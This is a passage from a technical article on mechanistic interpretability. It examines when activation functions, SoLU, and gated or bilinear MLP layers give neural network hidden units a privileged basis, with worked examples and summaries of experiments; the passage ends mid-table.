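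Grigsby and colleagues call symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling *hidden symmetries*, and describe several ways they arise for particular weights. If a unit is off for every input, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. If two units in neighbouring layers are never on together, the weight between them doesn't matter. If the vectors entering a layer always lie in a smaller subspace, the way the layer's weights act on directions outside that subspace is arbitrary. Some of these symmetries don't make neurons arbitrary. Changing the weights of a unit that is always off, for instance, does not mix the active units.

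How common such symmetries are depends on the network's shape. In experiments with randomly initialized ReLU networks, Grigsby and colleagues estimated that the probability of having hidden symmetries rises towards 1 as depth increases, and falls towards 0 as the width and the number of inputs increase together. They also proved that if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a set of weight settings with nonzero volume has no hidden symmetries. These results are about random weights and don't show how often training produces hidden symmetries. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) finds that ReLU networks also have symmetries spanning at least three layers, whereas all the symmetries of tanh networks change one layer at a time.

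LeakyReLU shows that the group is a poor guide to the size of the effect. For every slope s between 0 and 1, its group is the same as ReLU's, but at s = 1 the function becomes the identity and the group includes every invertible matrix. The error caused by a rotation, however, shrinks gradually as s approaches 1. LeakyReLU(x) equals sx + (1 − s)ReLU(x), so if one rotates the units and undoes the rotation as though the layer were linear, the linear part comes out right and the error is exactly (1 − s) times the error for ReLU. For the input (1, −1) in the earlier example, the error is 1 with ReLU, 0.1 with a slope of 0.9, and 0.01 with a slope of 0.99. All three layers have an architecturally privileged basis according to the test, but a rotation would be hard to notice in the last one.

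Godfrey and colleagues trained ResNet20s with different slopes and stitched them using ReLU's allowed changes. The losses from stitching were similar for slopes below 1, as the group would suggest. But the networks' accuracy fell from about 89% at a slope of 0.1 to 73% at 0.9 and 42% at 1, which made the results hard for them to interpret. A network that already classifies most images wrongly can't lose much more accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the privilege fades as gradually as the algebra implies.

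Neurons can also cancel each other's nonlinearity. For every x,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x,

because one of the two terms is always zero. GELU has the same property. GELU(x) − GELU(−x) is xΦ(x) + xΦ(−x), and Φ(x) and Φ(−x) add up to 1. Two neurons with opposite incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights therefore pass a number through the layer unchanged.

With two such pairs, four neurons carry two numbers, and one can rotate those numbers freely. If the first pair carried x₁ and the second x₂, they can carry (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2 instead, and the outgoing weights can undo the rotation for every input. This changes what each neuron responds to but not the network's function. It does not contradict the theorem, which requires the test to hold for all vectors with four coordinates. The vectors entering these neurons always have the form (x₁, x₂, −x₁, −x₂), so they fill only a two-dimensional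 subspace. The arrangement is inefficient because it uses two neurons for each number.

An elementwise activation privileges a layer's basis to the extent that the network uses the nonlinearity. Tanh maps 0.1 to 0.0997, so a tanh layer whose inputs stay that small can be rotated with almost no error. It maps 2 to 0.96, less than half the input, so rotating a layer with inputs that large would cause substantial error. This can also vary within one layer. Units that switch on and off across the data are tied to their axes, while always-on units or cancelling pairs in the same layer can exchange their contents without affecting the output.

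## Why elementwise activations can pull features onto the axes

The symmetry argument shows that we can't freely rotate a layer that makes real use of an elementwise activation function, but it doesn't determine where in that layer the features will lie. In two dimensions, elementwise tanh acts differently along the axes than in other directions, but the diagonals are special too. The only changes of basis that tanh allows are reordering coordinates and flipping signs, which map axes to axes and diagonals to diagonals. If features only had to lie along special directions, the diagonals would work as well as the axes. Predicting that features will lie on the axes therefore requires a reason why that arrangement works better or uses fewer resources.

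### Filtering out interference

When features overlap, the network often estimates a slightly nonzero value for an absent feature, an error called *interference*. A ReLU can remove this error only along the axis of the neuron it acts on.

Suppose two sparse features never have negative strengths, and whenever one is present with strength 1, overlap earlier in the network adds −0.3 to the estimate of the other. If the features lie on the axes and only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the hidden units receive (1, −0.3). ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which removes the error.

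Now store feature 1 along (1, 1)/√2 and feature 2 along (−1, 1)/√2. The same situation gives the hidden units

(1, 1)/√2 − 0.3·(−1, 1)/√2 = (1.3, 0.7)/√2.

Both entries are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the error remains. If feature 2 is present instead, the units receive (−1.3, 0.7)/√2. ReLU sets the first entry to zero, which removes most of the signal. Projecting the result onto either feature direction then gives 0.35.

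| Feature present | Estimates with features on the axes | Estimates with features at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and −0.3 |
| Feature 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.35 and 0.35 |

Different output weights would not fix this, because the size of the error depends on what else is active. When feature 1 is present, a linear readout for feature 2 gives 0 at every size of error only if both its weights are zero, and then it would never detect feature 2.

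Elhage and colleagues derive the same effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, for a network with one output ReLU per feature. When feature i alone is present with strength 1, its interference with feature j adds

Iⱼ·ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

to the training error, where Iⱼ is the importance of feature j and bⱼ is a bias. If the two directions have a negative dot product and the bias is zero, the interference costs nothing. A negative bias also makes small positive overlaps free, though it lowers the estimate when feature j really is present. In this network each feature has its own output coordinate by construction, so the formula shows the benefit of having a ReLU to oneself and leaves open whether training will arrange a hidden layer that way.

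The argument also depends on the shape of the activation function. GELU turns −0.3 into about −0.11, which removes more than half of the error, while tanh turns it into −0.29 and removes almost none. So filtering is a reason to expect alignment in layers with ReLU or GELU when features are mostly absent and never negative, but any alignment in tanh layers must have another cause.

### A toy model with a ReLU in the hidden layer

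Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether a hidden ReLU does pull features onto the axes. The input is a list of ten numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the ten numbers through five hidden neurons and reproduce them:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Errors on each feature count 0.75 times as much as errors on the one before. The first ReLU prevents the hidden layer from being rotated freely, so one can read the features each neuron represents directly from the entries of W. Such small networks often get stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest error.

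| How often each feature is present | Best solution found |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Every neuron represents one feature |
| 20 to 50% | Three neurons represent one feature each; two neurons share three features |
| 15% | Two neurons represent one feature each; three neurons share five features |
| 12% | One neuron represents one feature; four neurons share six features |
| 5 to 8% | All five neurons share eight features |
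| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each of the ten features can have its own pair. This sparsest solution is partially basis-aligned, but no neuron has a single meaning, just as in the cat, car and tree example.

An acknowledged weakness of the model is that copying numbers doesn't require a hidden ReLU, so the ReLU only makes the task harder. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes the biases positive enough that the neurons behave linearly, which restores the freedom to rotate. Without biases but with enough features, the average of many features has the same effect.

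They therefore built another model whose task requires the hidden ReLU. It receives 100 features, now between −1 and 1, and has to output the absolute value of each one using 40 neurons. A single absolute value takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a small version with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution. In the larger model, every neuron represented a single feature as long as each feature was present at least 30% of the time. A few neurons were slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all of them were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. At intermediate levels, the model had both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and the single-feature neurons tended to represent the most important features.

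This is better evidence than the copying task provides, but it comes from a task that favours alignment. The network has to compute a separate nonlinear function of each feature, which suits a layer of separate nonlinear neurons. Real networks may more often need functions of several features at once.

### The energy argument

One argument comes from neuroscience. Biological neurons use energy to fire, and they cannot fire at a negative rate. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) asked which representation of several independent factors uses the least energy under these constraints.

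Their first theorem assumes that the neurons' activities are a linear function of the factors plus a bias, z = Me + b. Each factor in e has mean zero and variance σ², and ranges from −a to a. Activities can't be negative, and the total variance of the neurons is fixed, which rules out setting every activity to zero. In the representations that meet these conditions with the lowest average squared activity, each neuron depends on at most one factor.

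The reason lies in the biases. Let two factors be spread evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that follows one factor needs a bias of 1 to stay nonnegative. After a 45-degree rotation the neurons follow (e₁ − e₂)/√2 and (e₁ + e₂)/√2, each of which can fall to −√2, so each needs a bias of √2. The variance is the same in both cases, but the squared biases now add up to 4 instead of 2, and the average energy rises from 2.67 to 4.67. For any matrix M, the average energy at the smallest possible biases is

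(σ² + a²)·Σ Mⱼₖ² + a²·Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|,

where the second sum runs over every neuron j and every two different factors k and l. The fixed variance settles the first term. The second term is zero only if no neuron mixes factors.

A second theorem covers networks that receive mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct them exactly. It requires the columns of the mixing matrix to be perpendicular and equally long, and it fixes the total size of the output weights. The published version wrongly included nonlinear representations. In a correction, Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with four ReLU neurons that respond to u, −u, v and −v, where u and v are the two factors rotated by 45 degrees. Every neuron mixes both factors, yet the code uses half the energy of the best linear code with output weights of the same size.

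The counterexample weakens the energy argument for ReLU networks. The energy of the four neurons is the average of u² + v², which rotation doesn't change, so opposite pairs aligned with the factors have the same energy as pairs at 45 degrees. The energy argument singles out the axes when biases keep the neurons switched on for all the data. When neurons can switch off, the evidence that features align with the axes comes from experiments.

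In those experiments, Whittington and colleagues gave networks with one linear hidden layer a mixture of six independent factors. Neurons specialized in single factors only when training did all three of the following: enforced nonnegativity, penalized large activities, and penalized large weights. A sparsity penalty did not have the same effect. ReLU networks with five hidden layers separated the factors in every layer, but when the researchers cubed the inputs, so that the early layers had to perform nonlinear computation, only the later layers separated them. Penalties on weights are common, but most networks are trained without a penalty on activity, so an ordinary ReLU network may lack one of the conditions that produced specialization here.

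Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, later found that the factors need not be independent, and that it matters more whether they reach their extreme values together. Suppose two uncorrelated factors each fall as low as −1. If they sometimes do so together, a neuron that adds them needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4. Two separate neurons each need a bias of 1, and the squares add up to 2, so separate neurons use less energy. But if the sum of the factors never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, so mixing uses less energy.

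For linear autoencoders (networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it), Dorrell and colleagues turned this into a necessary and sufficient condition. The best representation has one factor per neuron exactly when the smallest convex shape around the data encloses an ellipse computed from the factors' lowest values and their correlations. In one dataset, removing a single point was enough to make the best representation mix factors.

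They also tested the idea in a nonlinear network that took images with one lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. The network used a ReLU, with penalties on activity and weights. When region and position varied independently, the hidden neurons specialized in one or the other. Removing the corner combinations from the training data made the neurons mix the two. Changes that made region and position just as dependent on each other but kept the corners caused less mixing. Without the penalties, the neurons did not specialize even when region and position were independent.

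Sparse features should meet the condition easily, because most of them can be absent at the same time. But the theorem also assumes more neurons than factors, so it doesn't apply to a layer that has to store more features than it has neurons.

### Moving the special directions

If the activation function causes alignment, changing its special directions should change where the activations lie. Bird tested this with the functions described earlier, which apply tanh along chosen directions instead of the stored axes. The networks were fully connected autoencoders trained on CIFAR images and MNIST handwritten digits. Bird measured activations in the compressed middle layer, and trained without normalization, regularization or any optimizer that might favour the stored axes.

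The measure, called *spotlight resonance*, is the fraction of activation vectors that lie inside a cone as it sweeps through the plane containing each pair of special directions. In the small MNIST network, the cone included vectors within about 26 degrees of its centre. If the activations cluster around the special directions, the fraction peaks each time the cone passes over one of them.

Bird found such peaks in the trained networks. On one with ten neurons, Bird repeated the sweep with random directions, the stored axes and the directions along which tanh acted. Only the tanh directions gave a clear oscillation. The stored axes produced one small peak that Bird could not explain with certainty. The activations followed the directions Bird had chosen for tanh, which is good evidence that the activation function caused the alignment, at least in these networks.

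The strength of the effect varied widely. The cone contained up to about 90% of the data in some planes and almost none in many others. When Bird used three evenly spaced directions in a plane, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, the activations consistently anti-aligned. Breaking the symmetry evidently influenced these networks too, but it pushed the activations away from those directions.

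Bird also tried to interpret a few hand-picked neurons in a larger CIFAR network. One separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs, horses and deer, perhaps because it responded to water and sky. Bird interpreted two others as a vehicle detector and an eye detector. These interpretations are subjective, and other neurons showed no such pattern.

All the functions in that study had special directions. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) tests what happens without them by comparing elementwise tanh with the isotropic version, which shortens a vector without turning it. The two functions agree exactly along the stored axes and differ elsewhere. The networks were again autoencoders, and every other component was chosen to treat all directions alike. Bird projected the activations onto planes spanned by pairs of axes, this time keeping their lengths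 as well as their angles.

With elementwise tanh, the activations tended to gather into discrete clusters around the axes, while with the isotropic version they tended to stay continuous. In preliminary results, the clustering coincided with larger reconstruction error, so alignment with the axes may make reconstruction less accurate even when a network has enough neurons.

The two versions of tanh differ in range as well as symmetry. In a layer with 24 neurons, elementwise tanh can produce vectors almost 4.9 units long, while the isotropic version never exceeds a length of 1. This difference might affect how activations spread out. However, Bird repeated the comparison with variants of LeakyReLU, which have a very different shape from tanh, and concluded that symmetry was the main predictor, which makes range a less likely explanation. Neither study shows how strong the effect would be in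 a transformer, where normalization, the optimizer and the training task may also favour particular directions.

### Softmax Linear Units

In the same year as the toy models, researchers at Anthropic tried to strengthen the pull towards the axes in full-sized language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU in the MLP with a function they called SoLU:

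SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where the multiplication is entry by entry. SoLU is not elementwise, because softmax makes the coordinates compete, but it privileges the same axes. Take two vectors of length 4. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) lies on an axis, and SoLU turns it into roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) is spread over all four neurons, and SoLU reduces it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature that lies on an axis gets through nearly intact, while one spread over many neurons shrinks.

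On its own, SoLU made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU restored performance. The models trained with both had 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

To compare interpretability, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five model sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron interpretable if one rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

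With SoLU and an extra LayerNorm, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers. At 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model, so SoLU may not account for all of the gain.

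The extra LayerNorm also makes the gain harder to interpret. SoLU turns the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm then turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1), however small the vector had become. The next matrix therefore receives the spread-out feature at full strength. Elhage and colleagues point out that the denominator of the softmax has no effect on the model's output at all, since

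LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x)).

The raters looked at the neurons before the LayerNorm, so the denominator does shrink the activations they saw. The researchers concluded from this algebra and their experiments that SoLU probably makes some features easier to interpret by hiding others in small activations. The recovery in performance fits that explanation, in which spread-out features were useful to the model and the LayerNorm made them available again.

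They later lost confidence in the rating method too, because a neuron's strongest activations may all share one meaning while its weaker ones do not. Many neurons in the absolute-value model behaved this way, with a large weight on one feature and small weights on several others. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) examined the full range of activations instead. The SoLU results show that an activation function can change what a neuron's strongest activations look like, but they are much weaker evidence that the neurons came to represent single features.

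### The pressure towards superposition

SoLU models perform worse without the LayerNorm, which suggests that language models benefit from storing features off the axes. In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one hidden dimension by giving feature 1 the weight 1 and feature 2 the weight −1, so the hidden value is x₁ − x₂. Two output ReLUs then compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both outputs are correct when at most one feature is present, but wrong when both are.

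If two features each appear independently in 1% of inputs, they appear together in only 1 input in 10,000. Leaving one of them out would cause an error in 1 input in 100. As features become rarer, the benefit of storing an extra one falls in proportion to its frequency, but the risk of two features colliding falls with the square of that frequency. In their small models, Elhage and colleagues found that as sparsity or importance changes, the best arrangement jumps abruptly from ignoring a feature or giving it its own dimension to storing it in superposition.

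ReLU favors giving each feature its own neuron, but it also filters out enough interference to make sharing neurons worthwhile. Without an activation function, storing more features than dimensions never helps in these models.

In a more elaborate example from the absolute-value networks, one neuron served two features, with input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it contributes the correct 1 to the first output but a wrong 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the neuron contributes the correct 1 to the second output and only 0.25 to the first. Nearly all the interference is therefore from the first feature to the second output. Another neuron strongly suppresses the second output when this error would occur, pushing it below zero so that the output ReLU sets it to zero.

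In the toy models, penalizing the sum of the hidden activations during training removed superposition but increased the error. Elhage and colleagues expected the loss in performance to be large in language models, which have information about many people and things that come up less than once in a million words. They also noted that this trade-off assumes a fixed number of neurons. If a network computed only the neurons active for a given input, it could split a shared neuron into several dedicated ones with little extra computation, and superposition might no longer be the best solution.

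Nobody knows how many features an ordinary language model has or how rare they are, so the toy models can't show how the two pressures balance in one. The balance may favour the axes more than the early work suggested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate overlapping features.

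## Whether gated and bilinear hidden units have a privileged basis

The toy models and the symmetry test concern hidden units that apply one function to one number, whereas gated linear units multiply two numbers together. Hidden unit i has a *gate vector* gᵢ, a *value vector* uᵢ and an *output vector* oᵢ. Its activation for the input x is

hᵢ = σ(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x),

and it adds hᵢoᵢ to the layer's output. The variants differ in the function σ. SwiGLU uses SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z), also called Swish, while GeGLU uses GELU and ReGLU uses ReLU. A *bilinear layer* has no σ, so its units compute (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x).

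*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines twelve open models. Those from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families use SwiGLU, and the two Gemma models use GeGLU. Qwen3 also uses SwiGLU, and Gemma 3 also uses GeGLU. Bilinear layers are mostly a research tool, although they perform well. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) cites Shazeer's comparison in language models of about 120 million parameters, where bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU and GELU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

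### The symmetries of a gated layer

As in an ordinary MLP, the order of the hidden units doesn't matter. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that a SwiGLU layer computes the same function after its units are reordered, as long as each unit's gate, value and output vectors move together, but not after every rotation.

Multiplying uᵢ by any nonzero number c and dividing oᵢ by c also leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the activation is proportional to uᵢ·x. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives this symmetry for all gated layers. An ordinary GELU unit does not have it. Since c can be negative, the sign of a gated unit's activation is arbitrary.

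No change to the output vector can compensate for rescaling the gate vector gᵢ. If an input gives a gate pre-activation of 1, doubling gᵢ raises the SiLU value from 0.73 to 1.76, a factor of about 2.4, and this factor varies with the input. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) therefore excludes the gate from SwiGLU's rescaling symmetries.

| Layer | Scales allowed for the gate vector | Scales allowed for the value vector |
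|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, GeGLU | only 1 | any nonzero number |
| ReGLU | any positive number | any nonzero number |
| Bilinear | any nonzero number | any nonzero number |

The earlier test for elementwise functions extends to gated layers. Let p be the list of all gate inputs gᵢ·x and q the list of all value inputs uᵢ·x, and write ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. If someone changes p by an invertible matrix A and q by an invertible matrix C, the next weights can compensate only if some matrix B satisfies

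σ(Ap) ⊙ (Cq) = B(σ(p) ⊙ q) for every p and q.

Comparing the terms that contain qⱼ in coordinate i gives

cᵢⱼ·σ((Ap)ᵢ) = bᵢⱼ·σ(pⱼ).

Suppose row i of C had two nonzero entries, in columns j and k. Then σ((Ap)ᵢ) would be a multiple of both σ(pⱼ) and σ(pₖ). Since pⱼ and pₖ can vary separately, σ((Ap)ᵢ) would have to be constant, which is impossible because (Ap)ᵢ takes every real value and σ is not constant. So C can only reorder and rescale coordinates, and the same holds for A and B by similar reasoning.

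This argument works for every σ in the table, including the bilinear layer's σ(z) = z, so the multiplication alone is enough to privilege the axes of the hidden space. However, the argument assumes that p and q can be any two vectors, whereas in a real layer both come from the same x. An MLP in Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 inputs and 3,072 hidden units, so 1,024 numbers determine all 6,144 entries of p and q. Most combinations of p and q therefore never occur, and the layer could have other symmetries.

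### Units that share a gate

Suppose several units have the same gate vector g. Put their value vectors in the rows of a matrix U and their output vectors in the columns of a matrix O. Together they add

σ(g·x)·OUx

to the output. Because σ(g·x) is a single number, one can replace U by MU and O by OM⁻¹ for any invertible matrix M, and M⁻¹ and M cancel. Within the group, the units are as arbitrary as the hidden units of the two-matrix network. They amount to one linear map that a common gate scales up or down.

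The gates therefore have to differ for the individual units to be special. If they differ only slightly, mixing the units causes only a small error. Take two units with separate outputs, value inputs q₁ and q₂, and gate factors s₁ and s₂, where a gate factor is the value of σ(gᵢ·x). Rotate the value vectors by 45 degrees and undo the rotation in the output weights. The errors in the two outputs are

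(s₂ − s₁)(q₁ + q₂)/2 and (s₂ − s₁)(q₁ − q₂)/2.

With gate factors of 1 and 0.9 and value inputs of 1 and 0, the rotation changes the layer's output from (1, 0) to (0.95, −0.05). If the second gate factor is 0, the output is (0.5, −0.5), far from the correct (1, 0).

Some evidence suggests that trained gates are usually distinct. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) grouped the units of a Qwen layer by linking any two whose gate vectors, ignoring sign, were within about 63 degrees of each other (a cosine similarity above 0.45). Most groups contained a single unit, though the largest had about 100. Because the threshold was so loose, even linked units could have very different gates.

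### Different units, same quadratic function

In a bilinear layer, the choice of units can be arbitrary even when their gates differ. For example, suppose two units compute x₁² and x₂² and write to the same output, giving x₁² + x₂². The first unit's gate and value vectors are both (1, 0), and the second's are both (0, 1). If all four vectors rotate by 45 degrees, the units compute (x₁ − x₂)²/2 and (x₁ + x₂)²/2, which still add up to x₁² + x₂². Any other angle would work too, because x₁² + x₂² is the squared length of the input.

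| Input | Original activations | Rotated activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |

This is consistent with the result about the hidden space, because the new activations are not the old ones in different coordinates. The original units have the same activations for (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the rotated units do not, so no matrix can convert the old activations into the new ones. The layer has an architecturally privileged basis, and each network has a definite set of neurons, but the function that both networks compute does not determine which set.

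Even the number of units can vary without changing the function. Two units that compute x₁² and x₂², with output weights 1 and −1, give x₁² − x₂². A single unit that computes (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) gives the same result.

Sharkey wrote that the choice of feature directions in a bilinear layer will always be "somewhat arbitrary", because linear transformations do not imply a privileged basis. This reasoning leaves out the role of the elementwise multiplication, but the conclusion is fair for a function like x₁² + x₂², for which no choice of directions is better than another.

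### When the units are unique

The hidden units in this example can be rotated because they share an output. If x₁² goes to one output and x₂² to another, the rotated units can no longer produce both outputs. Any weighted sum of (x₁ − x₂)² and (x₁ + x₂)² has equal coefficients for x₁² and x₂², so it can't equal x₁² alone.

Whether a bilinear layer's hidden units are unique is a question about *tensor decomposition*. Each output of the layer is a quadratic function xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix. Stacking these matrices for all the outputs gives a three-dimensional array, called a third-order tensor. Each hidden unit contributes one simple term to this tensor. The units are unique if only one set of such terms adds up to the tensor, apart from reordering the units, rescaling their vectors, and swapping a unit's gate and value vectors.

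For units that compute squares, eigenvectors give a simple criterion. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, by a factor called its eigenvalue.) Suppose there are as many units as inputs and the rows gᵢ of the matrix G are linearly independent. Two outputs then have the matrices

Q = GᵀDG and Q′ = GᵀD′G,

where D and D′ are diagonal and contain each unit's weights dᵢ and d′ᵢ for these outputs. If no dᵢ is zero, then

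Q⁻¹Q′ = G⁻¹(D⁻¹D′)G.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the ratios d′ᵢ/dᵢ, and its eigenvectors are the columns of G⁻¹. If all the ratios differ, the eigenvectors, and therefore the units, are unique up to order and scale. If two units write to the same output direction, their ratios are equal for every choice of outputs, and one can mix the two units as in the example.

A unit with different gate and value vectors computes a difference of two squares, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. A version of the argument also covers these units if their output directions differ and all of their gate and value vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least twice as many inputs as units. Language models have more hidden units than inputs, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

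That does not make their units arbitrary. A bilinear layer with the dimensions of Qwen3-0.6B's MLP would have about 9.4 million weights, while its tensor would have about 537 million independent entries. To compute the same function, two different sets of units would have to produce the same value for every entry. This seems unlikely to happen by accident, although comparing the counts does not prove that it can't.

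Stronger guarantees exist for higher powers. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) describes recent work showing that, in deep networks with polynomial activations, a high enough degree makes the weights unique up to reordering and scaling. These results are *generic*, meaning that they hold for almost all weights but can fail for special ones. The degree matters because rotating the units in x₁² + x₂² leaves the function unchanged, while rotating those in x₁³ + x₂³ by 45 degrees gives a different function, (x₁³ + 3x₁x₂²)/√2.

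Training may well favour special weights, such as ones that give several units the same output direction. If two output directions are merely close, the units are unique in theory, but quite different units can give almost the same function. Uniqueness also does not imply that a unit corresponds to a feature a person would recognize.

### Reading eigenvectors instead of units

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a method that does not depend on the choice of units. One picks an output direction, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5, and calculates its matrix Q. The output in that direction is then

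xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

where the vᵢ are the eigenvectors of Q, all perpendicular to one another, and the λᵢ are their eigenvalues. Any set of units that computes the same function gives the same Q, so it gives the same eigenvectors too. The exception is when eigenvalues coincide. For x₁² + x₂², both eigenvalues are 1 and any two perpendicular directions will do.

In small networks trained to classify MNIST digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the top horizontal stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. Across five training runs, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the size of the network.

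An earlier paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), *Weight-based Decomposition*, matched each eigenvector with its closest counterpart in another network. Similarities were around 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors per digit in networks of the same size, but only 0.5 to 0.6 when one network was ten times narrower. Keeping just ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The networks had evidently learned similar functions in similar ways, though this similarity does not show that individual units would have been less consistent.

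Pearce and colleagues ran a better test of interpretability, using a task with a known solution. They trained a bilinear network to detect whether an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. They consistently found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the required similarity. The task suits a bilinear network especially well because the image's projection onto each eigenvector is squared, so a pattern and its opposite produce the same response.

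The same property can give an eigenvector two meanings. In the earlier paper, the positive and negative parts of one eigenvector represented 1s with different slopes. Requiring eigenvectors to be perpendicular is also a convention of the method. A single unit can compute x₁x₂, but the method expresses this product as half the difference between the squares of the input's components along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If the underlying features are not perpendicular, the eigenvectors will mix them.

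A further problem is that the middle layers of deep networks have no obvious output directions. In language models, Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, so their analysis depended on data as well as weights. On inputs where an autoencoder feature was active, predictions of its strength from a single eigenvector correlated with the true value at about 0.65 on average. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features.

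The earlier paper treats a privileged basis as an obstacle because it prevents researchers from rewriting an ordinary MLP in terms of features. Elhage and colleagues regarded it as a precondition for interpreting single units. These views are compatible, because a privileged basis provides candidate directions to researchers who have none, and the freedom to choose a basis becomes useful once they have a good set.

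### Bilinear units inside SwiGLU

SwiGLU layers can inherit the bilinear layer's ambiguity, because SiLU has the same cancellation property as ReLU and GELU:

SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z.

Two SwiGLU units with opposite gate vectors, opposite value vectors and the same output vector therefore compute

SiLU(g·x)(u·x) + SiLU(−g·x)(−u·x) = (g·x)(u·x),

which is exactly one bilinear unit. Pairs of GeGLU or ReGLU units do the same. Four SwiGLU units can compute x₁² + x₂² in this way, and one can rotate their gate and value vectors together by any angle without affecting the output.

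The connection applies to the layer as a whole. Shi and Fu split the output of a SwiGLU layer without biases, f(x), into an even part, which stays the same when x changes sign, and an odd part, which changes sign with x. The even part is

(f(x) + f(−x))/2 = ½·Σ (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x)oᵢ,

or half the output of a bilinear layer with the same weights. Any information about the units that the bilinear layer leaves open has to come from the odd part. In pairs of opposite units the odd parts cancel, so this information is missing.

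SwiGLU units can also be nearly bilinear without forming pairs. For large positive z, SiLU(z) is close to z (SiLU(5) is about 4.97), so a unit whose gate input g·x always stays in that range computes almost exactly (g·x)(u·x). Near zero, SiLU(z) is close to z/2, and the unit computes about half that product. How freely a trained layer's hidden basis can be changed therefore depends on the range of its gate inputs as well as its formula.

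In their main experiments, Shi and Fu reconstructed the weights of isolated layers from the layers' outputs and compared them with the real weights. The results indicate how much of this freedom trained layers have. The procedure aims to recover each gate vector, including its length and sign, and the matrix oᵢuᵢᵀ, which determines the value and output vectors except for a scale factor that can be moved from one to the other.

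In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, using 256 of its 2,048 input coordinates, each of the 8,192 reconstructed gates matched a real one with a cosine of at least 0.99993. The search kept only one of any gates that pointed in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions, so a complete set of matches suggests that no two hidden units in this layer have the same or opposite gates.

The experiments don't prove that the weights are unique, and they worked this well only when the layer's arithmetic was very precise. When a Qwen3 layer ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the reconstruction's median output error was about 4.6%. Most of the reconstructed gates matched the real ones almost perfectly, but the worst had a cosine of 0.05 with its real counterpart. Evidently, a layer can approximate another's function fairly well without having all the same units.

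### Reading a gated unit

Looking only at a gated unit's strongest activations can be especially misleading, because its gate and value inputs can each be positive or negative.

| Gate input | Value input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive |
| positive | negative | negative |
| negative | positive | negative, usually weak |
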